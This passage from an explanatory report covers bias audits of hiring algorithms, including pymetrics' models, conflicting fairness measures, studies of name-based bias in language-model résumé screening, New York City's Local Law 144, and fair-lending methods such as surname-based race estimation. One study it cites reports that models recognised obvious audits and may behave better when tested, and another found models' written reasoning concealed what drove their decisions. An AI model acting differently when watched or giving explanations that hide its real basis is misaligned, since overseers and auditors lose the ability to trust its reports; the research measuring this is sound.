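| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications from the group that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had passed at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

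About a tenth of the tested positions had adverse impact against black applicants, but those positions drew about a quarter of black people's applications. The share of people is higher still, at 30.70%, because someone who applied to several positions counts even if only one had adverse impact. Many of these people got a recommendation anyway. The last row is the best guide to how many outcomes the gaps affected, which for black applicants is 7.45% of their applications.

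Grouping similar jobs would not have solved the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the ratios within broad occupations, such as management or sales, only the architecture and engineering group fell below 0.8, for both black and Asian applicants. Among occupations with at least 30 tested positions, the share of positions with adverse impact against black applicants ranged from 3.1% in sales to 16.7% in computing and mathematics.

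The data have serious gaps. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had identified themselves as members of the racial group being tested. They expect their counts to understate the problem, because they missed affected people and couldn't test smaller positions. The counts probably do understate the number of people affected, but the missing answers could raise or lower the ratio for any single position.

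The results also do not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how well the models predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They applied a US standard to applicants from many countries and assumed a single cut-off, although some clients sorted applicants into more than two categories.

Even so, models that pymetrics said it had tested for adverse impact before launch had adverse impact once in use. The problem the Northeastern auditors worried about with the bias group could explain this, but nobody has confirmed it.

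This case supports both sides. Defenders of company checks can point out that the vendor's test before launch failed to predict results for particular jobs, and that results for sales jobs were a poor guide to those for computing jobs. But Bommasani and colleagues found these differences by using the same calculation for jobs as different as bank analyst and warehouse labourer. US guidelines already call for job-by-job comparison, although New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to let auditors merge the records of different jobs and employers.

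### People whom every model rejects

Auditing one job at a time can also miss problems that arise when one vendor's models score the same person at several employers. When someone applied for another job through pymetrics within 330 days, the company reused their earlier game results instead of having them play again. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so an applicant could unknowingly get the same score twice.

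Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been unrelated and each position had rejected the overall average of 41.8% of its applicants, that figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which had no common screening system. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what chance would produce.

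Some of the people pymetrics' models kept rejecting may have been weak candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of their quality. They did have pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job. But many of those recommendations would have been for jobs the person didn't want or live near. In a more realistic simulation, people would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

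Only the vendor, or an outsider with records from many employers, can see this pattern, because it doesn't show up in any single employer's deployment. The simulation also suggests a common audit method, in which an auditor puts the same group of people through every model a vendor sells and compares the results.

### Why fairness measures can conflict

Even with complete records for every job, an auditor has to choose what to compare. The pymetrics studies compared selection rates, but comparing error rates can lead to the opposite verdict on the same program.

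The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained part of the reason with an equation that holds for any group and any program that passes or rejects people:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group's applicants who would do the job well. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of good candidates the program rejects. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of the people it passes who would do well. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuitable candidates it passes.

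The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 100 with a base rate of 0.5, 50 candidates are suitable and 50 are unsuitable. If the FNR is 0.2, the program passes 40 of the suitable candidates. If the PPV is 0.8, those 40 are four-fifths of everyone it passes, so it also passes 10 unsuitable candidates, and the FPR is 10/50, or 0.20. A second group has a base rate of 0.2 and the same PPV and FNR.

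| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Good candidates | 50 | 20 |
| Good candidates passed | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable candidates passed | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FNR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The employer can say that the program is fair because suitable candidates are equally likely to pass in either group, and candidates who pass are equally likely to be suitable. A critic can reply that unsuitable candidates in group A are four times as likely to pass as those in group B. Someone who applies the four-fifths rule will find that group B's impact ratio is only 0.4, and all three sets of calculations are correct.

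A better program could reduce these conflicts but usually couldn't eliminate them. If nothing changed for group A, the program would have to pass 40 people from group B to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. Only 20 of them could be good candidates, so the PPV for group B would be at most 0.5. The program could instead reach that ratio by passing just 25 people from group A, but then it would reject at least half of that group's good candidates. The PPV, FNR and FPR can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the program completely avoids at least one kind of mistake.

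The base rates are also disputable. An employer usually estimates them from its own records of who did well, and if a manager underrates women, good women will look like bad hires in those records. How much to trust the records depends on the job and the employer. This is a stronger argument from context than the observation that AI has many uses, because auditors could not determine which measure is right however much data or access they had.

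The law can determine which standard an audit uses, as it largely did for pymetrics. The company was interested in testing combinations of race and sex, but Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute. Bommasani and colleagues later tested those combinations and found adverse impact against black women at 8.48% of positions, which received 43.84% of black women's applications. The figure may be high partly because each group was now compared with the best result among eight groups instead of four.

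### How context changes a language model's bias

Many newer hiring tools use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read résumés. The employer's prompt, the written instructions and background it gives the model, becomes part of the system. Two employers using the same model can get different biases if they describe themselves differently in their prompts.

Karvonen and Marks showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. They gave the models real résumés, changed only the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. In this simple test the bias was close to zero.

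They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always favouring black over white candidates and women over men. One Mistral model's gap grew from 2 points to 11.

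The effect was hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, three leading models favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, then came back when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% rule. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap remained after they deleted that language.

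Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the model never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning.

Removing names would not have been enough either, because the models also favoured candidates who mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The most effective fix was to find the patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked race and sex, and hold them at a neutral midpoint. This always cut the gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally lacks.

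These results strongly support testing each deployment, because a developer could honestly report no bias and still sell a model that discriminates under a customer's prompt. Employers also have little reason to trust their own intuition, since even the researchers guessed wrong about the cause. Karvonen and Marks found the problem from outside the companies, by running one procedure with different companies' descriptions.

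### Tests of newer models

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones do not all behave the same way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a typically black or white name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released in 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

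A company that replaces one model with another can therefore reverse the direction of its bias, and an audit done before the switch would not reveal the change. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the candidate's profile and a job title, employer, location and date, and asked for a one-word reply, so the clean result for GPT-5.4-mini doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks produced by adding more context.

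The wording of a job posting can also affect the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. When a posting stressed qualities such as drive and independence, the models gave female candidates lower scores. Language about cooperation partly reversed this. So the bias doesn't always favour women, and an employer could change its direction by editing a posting.

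An audit's result also depends on the question the auditor asks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for the same candidates. All five gave the male versions average salaries about 1% to 3% higher, but the suggested jobs differed only slightly. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study had favoured women when asked whether to call the candidate. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because Keita and colleagues changed some of the adjectives in each résumé as well as the name and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap.

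Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that using different clues that a person belonged to the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models also nearly always identified an obvious audit as one, so good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to real applicants.

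This is mainly a problem for audits that rely on one prompt. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) compared ways of distributing a fixed number of questions. They used statements about stereotypes rather than job applications, and varied the task, the wording and the point of view. When they put all the questions into one template, the bias score differed from the result for the full set of conditions by an average of 10.63 points. Spreading the questions at random across the conditions reduced the error to 1.86 points. A standard could require auditors to spread their questions across varied hiring prompts, including the employer's own.

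### The parts of an audit that can be standard

An audit standard could set the procedure, the unit of analysis, the records and the form of the report. The usual unit should be one job at one employer, with the cut-off, model version and prompt that the employer actually uses. Auditors could also pool results across jobs, for instance to find people whom every model rejects, but a good pooled result shouldn't excuse a bad result for a particular job.

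Positions with few applicants are the main difficulty. Fewer than half of pymetrics' 1,746 positions had enough black applicants who had stated their race for Bommasani and colleagues to test. For the rest, an auditor could run a common set of test applicants through the model and monitor the real results as they accumulate. The auditor should report that the evidence for these positions is insufficient, rather than assume they pass because other positions did.

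None of this is possible without records. For each applicant, the employer would need to keep the score, the final decision and, if the applicant has agreed to disclose them, race and sex. The vendor would need to keep old versions of the model so that someone could rerun them. Common reporting rules would require the auditor to give separate figures for positions, applications and people, along with the amount of missing data and the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will make vendors less willing to share such records, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

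The choice of measure depends on which mistakes matter most in a given deployment. A standard can require auditors to report selection rates and error rates side by side, but it can't combine them into one correct answer. There is also no natural threshold for an acceptable gap. A regulator can investigate whenever the ratio between two groups' selection rates falls below 0.8, as US agencies have done, but a ratio of 0.79 may be defensible for one job and a ratio of 0.85 indefensible for another.

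Whether a gap is justified depends on the particular deployment more than any other part of an audit does. If the retailer's program deducts points for years out of work, someone has to find out whether people who have taken that time off do worse as store managers, and whether another rule would work as well. A hospital that hires nurses with the same program might have a better reason for the deduction, because clinical skills can go out of date. The retailer's managers have information that an auditor needs to answer these questions, but they also have an interest in the answers.

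## What New York City's compulsory bias audits showed

New York City tried to apply one audit method to many different deployments with Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an outside auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. No other government had required such audits of commercial AI systems. Few employers have published an audit, and the published ones show little about how applicants fare. Opponents of compulsory audits can cite this record as proof that they don't work, though supporters can answer that the city wrote a narrow law and hardly enforced it.

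### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or promotion. A program that screens résumés can fall under the law even if a person makes the final decision. The law doesn't cover programs that search a database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there.

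The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. A full audit contains 23 impact ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

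Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and, according to the city's guidance, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although someone could still sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

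Auditors normally have to use records from actual use of the tool. They may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so a pooled result can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. If an auditor decides there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the city has set no standards for producing it.

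An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Employers and vendors hire their own auditors, so these are commissioned audits, even though the law calls the auditors independent.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost $547,500.

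### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

The law clearly covers the retailer that interviews only people who score 70 or more. If the retailer instead gave the score 30% of the weight in its decision, and work experience and a written answer 35% each, the same program would fall outside the law, even if it still kept many women from getting an interview. The retailer itself judges whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

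Groves and colleagues traced the dispute over this wording through 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral, but readers can see the wording's effect in the rules themselves. The definition of machine learning also leaves out programs whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose them to discriminate.

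### How few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking for an audit report and the notice that employers must give applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

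About 95% of employers had no posted audit, but Wright and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean they were all breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may have no automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has kept private or put where nobody can find it. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they don't know how many are required to. The researchers use the term "null compliance" to mean that nobody can tell from the absence of an audit whether an employer has broken the law.

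They also emailed the employers, with help from Consumer Reports, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied. But a real applicant would have had the same trouble finding the audits. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and some employers had put the audit among privacy policies and diversity statements. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered by the law.

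Gerchick and colleagues, whose team included two American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) staff members, searched for much longer. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the difference doesn't measure lawbreaking. But it suggests that the public could read audit results for very little of the hiring software in use.

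### Why bad results may stay private

The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had a good reason to publish favourable audits and hide the others. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a discrimination case, and the law does not protect employers that disclose a problem. A company's lawyers could reasonably decide that risking a city fine was safer than publishing an unfavourable audit.

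Some employers may have withheld unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post it. Another employer took its audit down before the students began their search. A copy that others had saved showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

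In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier result. A full audit has 20 ratios, excluding those for the groups with the highest rates, which are 1 by definition. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, nearly half of full audits would contain at least one that low. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are often small. None came from comparing men with women overall.

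### What the published audits contained

Even careful readers could seldom tell what the audits' figures referred to. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. The law requires employers to publish the date they started using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but pooling data across employers often made it impossible to tell how many of them had applied to the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules may allow this, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little from the shared results about how JetBlue used its tool.

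Another 16% of the reports used test data, and some of those audits were close to meaningless. One set gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which were unrelated to how the tool would have rated anyone. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

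### How missing data can turn a pass into a failure

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The city's rules leave these people out of the calculation and require only that the employer publish their number. Gerchick and colleagues put bounds on the results as in the retailer's case, by assuming that all the unlabelled people belong to one group and either all failed or all passed. For a group with n known applicants, of whom s passed, and x unlabelled people, the limits are:

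s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing each limit by the top group's selection rate gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios.

In another worked example from the city's rules, a tool passes 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The white selection rate is the highest of any group, so the black applicants' rate is divided by it, giving a ratio of 0.84. There are also 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. The table assumes that race is missing for all 250 and keeps the white selection rate fixed.

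| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants among them | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the city's example | – | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All are black | 250 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Same racial mix as the other applicants | 38 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The tool meets the four-fifths rule on the published figures but could fail it under either assumption about the missing people. Across the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group, and 28% could be if the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

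These are worst cases. The 0.77 in the table assumes that the tool rejected all 38 unlabelled black applicants. If it passed them at the same rate as the other black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.84. The calculation shows that many published passes are unreliable, but it can't show that any particular tool failed.

Employers could easily reduce the uncertainty, because they know how many of the unlabelled people passed. If 115 of the 250 passed, at most 135 could be black applicants who were rejected, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for unlabelled applicants, which New York doesn't require.

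### What got in the auditors' way

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits, mainly auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Their biggest practical problem was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the records, and the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Others encountered non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers.

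Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed their tools therefore couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said people still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. If it also assumed that half of the applicants who passed were women, the women's impact ratio would be 1 whatever the tool did.

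The auditors disagreed about what their job was. Some thought they should only assess a tool, while others sold advice on how to improve it, which could be more profitable than the audit. Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit and argued that this counted as independent, although the rules exclude the employer's own employees. One auditor pointed out that the city gave almost no guidance on how to select records, so a dishonest auditor could easily choose ones that gave excellent results.

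These accounts support BSA's warning that companies could shop around for a favourable audit, but they come from a small group. The researchers invited 42 people, and not every firm with a published audit took part.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, usually handles matters such as business licences and consumer rights. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told a city council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had received few complaints.

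The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same audits.

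*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the 17 potential violations. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the ones with repeated HireVue results. Nobody has established that all 17 were real violations, and one company may account for several. But the department found one problem where another public body found 17, so it probably wasn't looking very hard. It had largely ignored its own written procedure for investigations and the city technology office that could have advised it.

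Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published no audit.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but applicants often can't tell that a program has scored them, let alone how much weight the score carried. Those who suspected it had trouble reporting it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

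It isn't clear how much more the department could have done under the law. Wright and colleagues thought it had no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

### What changed in 2026

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, and closer checks of published audits with help from the city's technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. Renewal had been a weakness, since Gerchick and colleagues had found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

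But the department declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised changes should improve the audits that employers already publish, but they do little to raise the risk of enforcement for employers that publish none.

The city doesn't seem to have changed the audit requirements. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on Local Law 144, mentions no amendment. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists planned consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral costs, but none on bias audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees,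 including in hiring, but doesn't amend Local Law 144. In August 2026, two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), still named the Comptroller's audit as the development under the law that employers should know about.

### What the law achieved

The law did create a market for bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and some vendors published audits that the law didn't require, presumably to attract customers. Researchers could also examine the published results, poor as they are, and Gerchick and colleagues have put them into a public dataset.

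The law also changed some companies' behaviour. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely among their staff. The same auditor said that clients who saw a bad result first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted it. Another interviewee described the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

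Some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That reduces bias from software, but it may not reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software can be biased too. The law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions that people make without a tool, so the published audits can't show whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

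### Whether the audits failed or the law did

The low number of audits is weak evidence about whether auditing works. Most employers never took part, and the main reason they gave was that the law didn't apply to them. Many may have been right, because the law defines the tools it covers so narrowly. The law left companies to decide whether they needed an audit, who would do it and, to a large extent, which data to use, so New York tested company discretion at least as much as outside auditing.

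The poor quality of the audits is better evidence against compulsory auditing, because it affected employers that did take part. Stricter enforcement alone would not have solved this. Fining every employer without an audit might have produced thousands more reports with pooled records, unexplained test data and pass marks that no employer used. Defenders of company checks can fairly say that the standard calculation was easy to complete and ignored how each employer used its tool.

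But most of these faults come from choices in the city's rules. The city could have required separate results for each large job at the employer's real cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues later made that kind of comparison with pymetrics' records, using the same impact ratio as New York. The city could also have banned random test data and required every audit to go to a public register. Even these weak audits could reveal gaps worth investigating, since 53% of the published ones contained a ratio below 0.8, but the law didn't require anyone to investigate them.

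Some problems would remain under a better law. Applicants can refuse to state their race, small employers have too few applicants for reliable results, and a city can't easily compel a vendor in another state to hand over data. Employers would also fear that an honest audit could be used against them in court. A legislature could offer some legal protection to employers that disclose a gap and fix it, but people the tool had already rejected could then have less chance of redress.

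Wright and colleagues' main proposal is to define the tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The retailer could no longer escape an audit by cutting the score's weight to 30%. The change would also require employers that barely look at the scores to pay for audits that might matter very little to their applicants.

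## Why lending and insurance are treated as exceptions

People who think outsiders cannot audit AI for bias in a standard way usually make an exception for finance and insurance. A lender makes a well-defined decision, later learns whether the borrower repaid, keeps records and has worked under discrimination law for decades. It answers to supervisors who can demand its files. Employers in New York shared few of these features. But lenders often don't know their applicants' race, and courts have never settled how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow a gap between groups. In 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator also stopped treating unintended gaps as discrimination.

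### How a fair-lending review works

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit generally, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits it in home loans. A fair-lending review of a model follows the same three steps as a disparate-impact case over hiring. Reviewers check whether the model's outcomes differ between groups, whether a business need justifies the difference, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

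Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) is one of the most detailed public accounts of such a review. It is the second of four reports by the civil rights law firm on Upstart, an online lending company. The reviewers first excluded applicants whom all of Upstart's partner banks would have refused under their own rules, such as a minimum credit score, because Upstart's model never evaluated them. They then set the loan amount and term to be the same for every remaining applicant, so that differences in what people had asked for would not affect the result.

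The reviewers calculated each group's impact ratio for approvals. Because interest rates are not pass or fail, they divided the gap between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rates vary. If black borrowers were offered 22% on average, white borrowers 20%, and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25.

A gap led to further work only if it was unlikely to be due to chance and was large enough to matter. Relman Colfax set the limits at an impact ratio below 0.90 or a price gap above 0.30. The first limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule because, the firm reasoned, engineers can change a credit model and predict the effect fairly well, while an employer may find it hard to tell whether a replacement hiring test would work.

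A limit of this kind also stops a trivial loss for one group from blocking a large gain for another. In the firm's hypothetical example, a new model raises the impact ratio for black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that rejected a model for any statistically significant loss might have to reject this one.

The reviewers did not adjust for credit scores or income when they measured the gap. Adjusting for them would have assumed that the lender needed those criteria in their existing form, and the search for an alternative is meant to test that assumption.

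A separate test looks for close proxies, meaning inputs that help the model only or mainly because they reveal a characteristic such as race. Many ordinary credit measures partly reveal age because older people have had accounts for longer. A lender can reduce this risk by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old.

### How to estimate race from a name and an address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages. A reviewer of any other lending model therefore starts with less information than an auditor of a hiring tool, who can use the answers of applicants who choose to report their race.

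The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, described in 2014 in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The reviewer looks up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names that gives the racial make-up of the people who have each one. For example, 73% of people called Smith described themselves as non-Hispanic white. The reviewer then finds the applicant's neighbourhood and looks up what share of the country's adults of each race live there. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

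P(race | surname, address) = P(race | surname) × P(address | race) / Σ [P(race | surname) × P(address | race)]

The sum runs over all the racial groups. Suppose 75% of people with a certain surname are white and 25% are black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 6 in 100,000 of its black adults. The weights are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for white and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for black, so the probability that the applicant is black is 1.5 / (0.75 + 1.5), or 0.67. The surname list covers only about 90% of the population, and the CFPB left out people whose surnames aren't on it.

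The reviewer could count everyone above some probability of being black as black, or split each person between groups. Relman Colfax split each person, so someone with a 50% probability of being black counted as half a black applicant. This tends to hide gaps between the groups. Suppose a lender approves 40% of black applicants and 60% of white applicants wherever they live, and gets 100 applications from each of two neighbourhoods.

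| Neighbourhood | Chance that each applicant is black | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 44 of 100 |
| Second | 0.2 | 56 of 100 |

The true impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Splitting each applicant gives a black approval rate of (0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 56) / 100, or 46.4%, and a white rate of 53.6%. The estimated ratio is 0.87, so a lender that clearly breaks the four-fifths rule seems to satisfy it. The method understates the gap because it counts some white applicants' approvals toward the black group and some black applicants' refusals toward the white group.

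*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses regression to correct this. In the example, approvals fall from 56% to 44% as the chance of being black rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A straight line through those two points gives the true rates, 60% at zero and 40% at one. On partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgages, the method cut the typical error in the black–white ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Its three authors work for a software vendor, but other research supports their finding. McCartan and Fisher report that a related correction cut errors by up to 84% when they estimated racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters.

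The correction fails if the neighbourhood itself affects approval, for example because people of the same race earn less there. Fisher and colleagues suggest using only surnames in that case, which gives a less precise estimate. *Imputing Race* compares several methods on loans whose borrowers had stated their race, and warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

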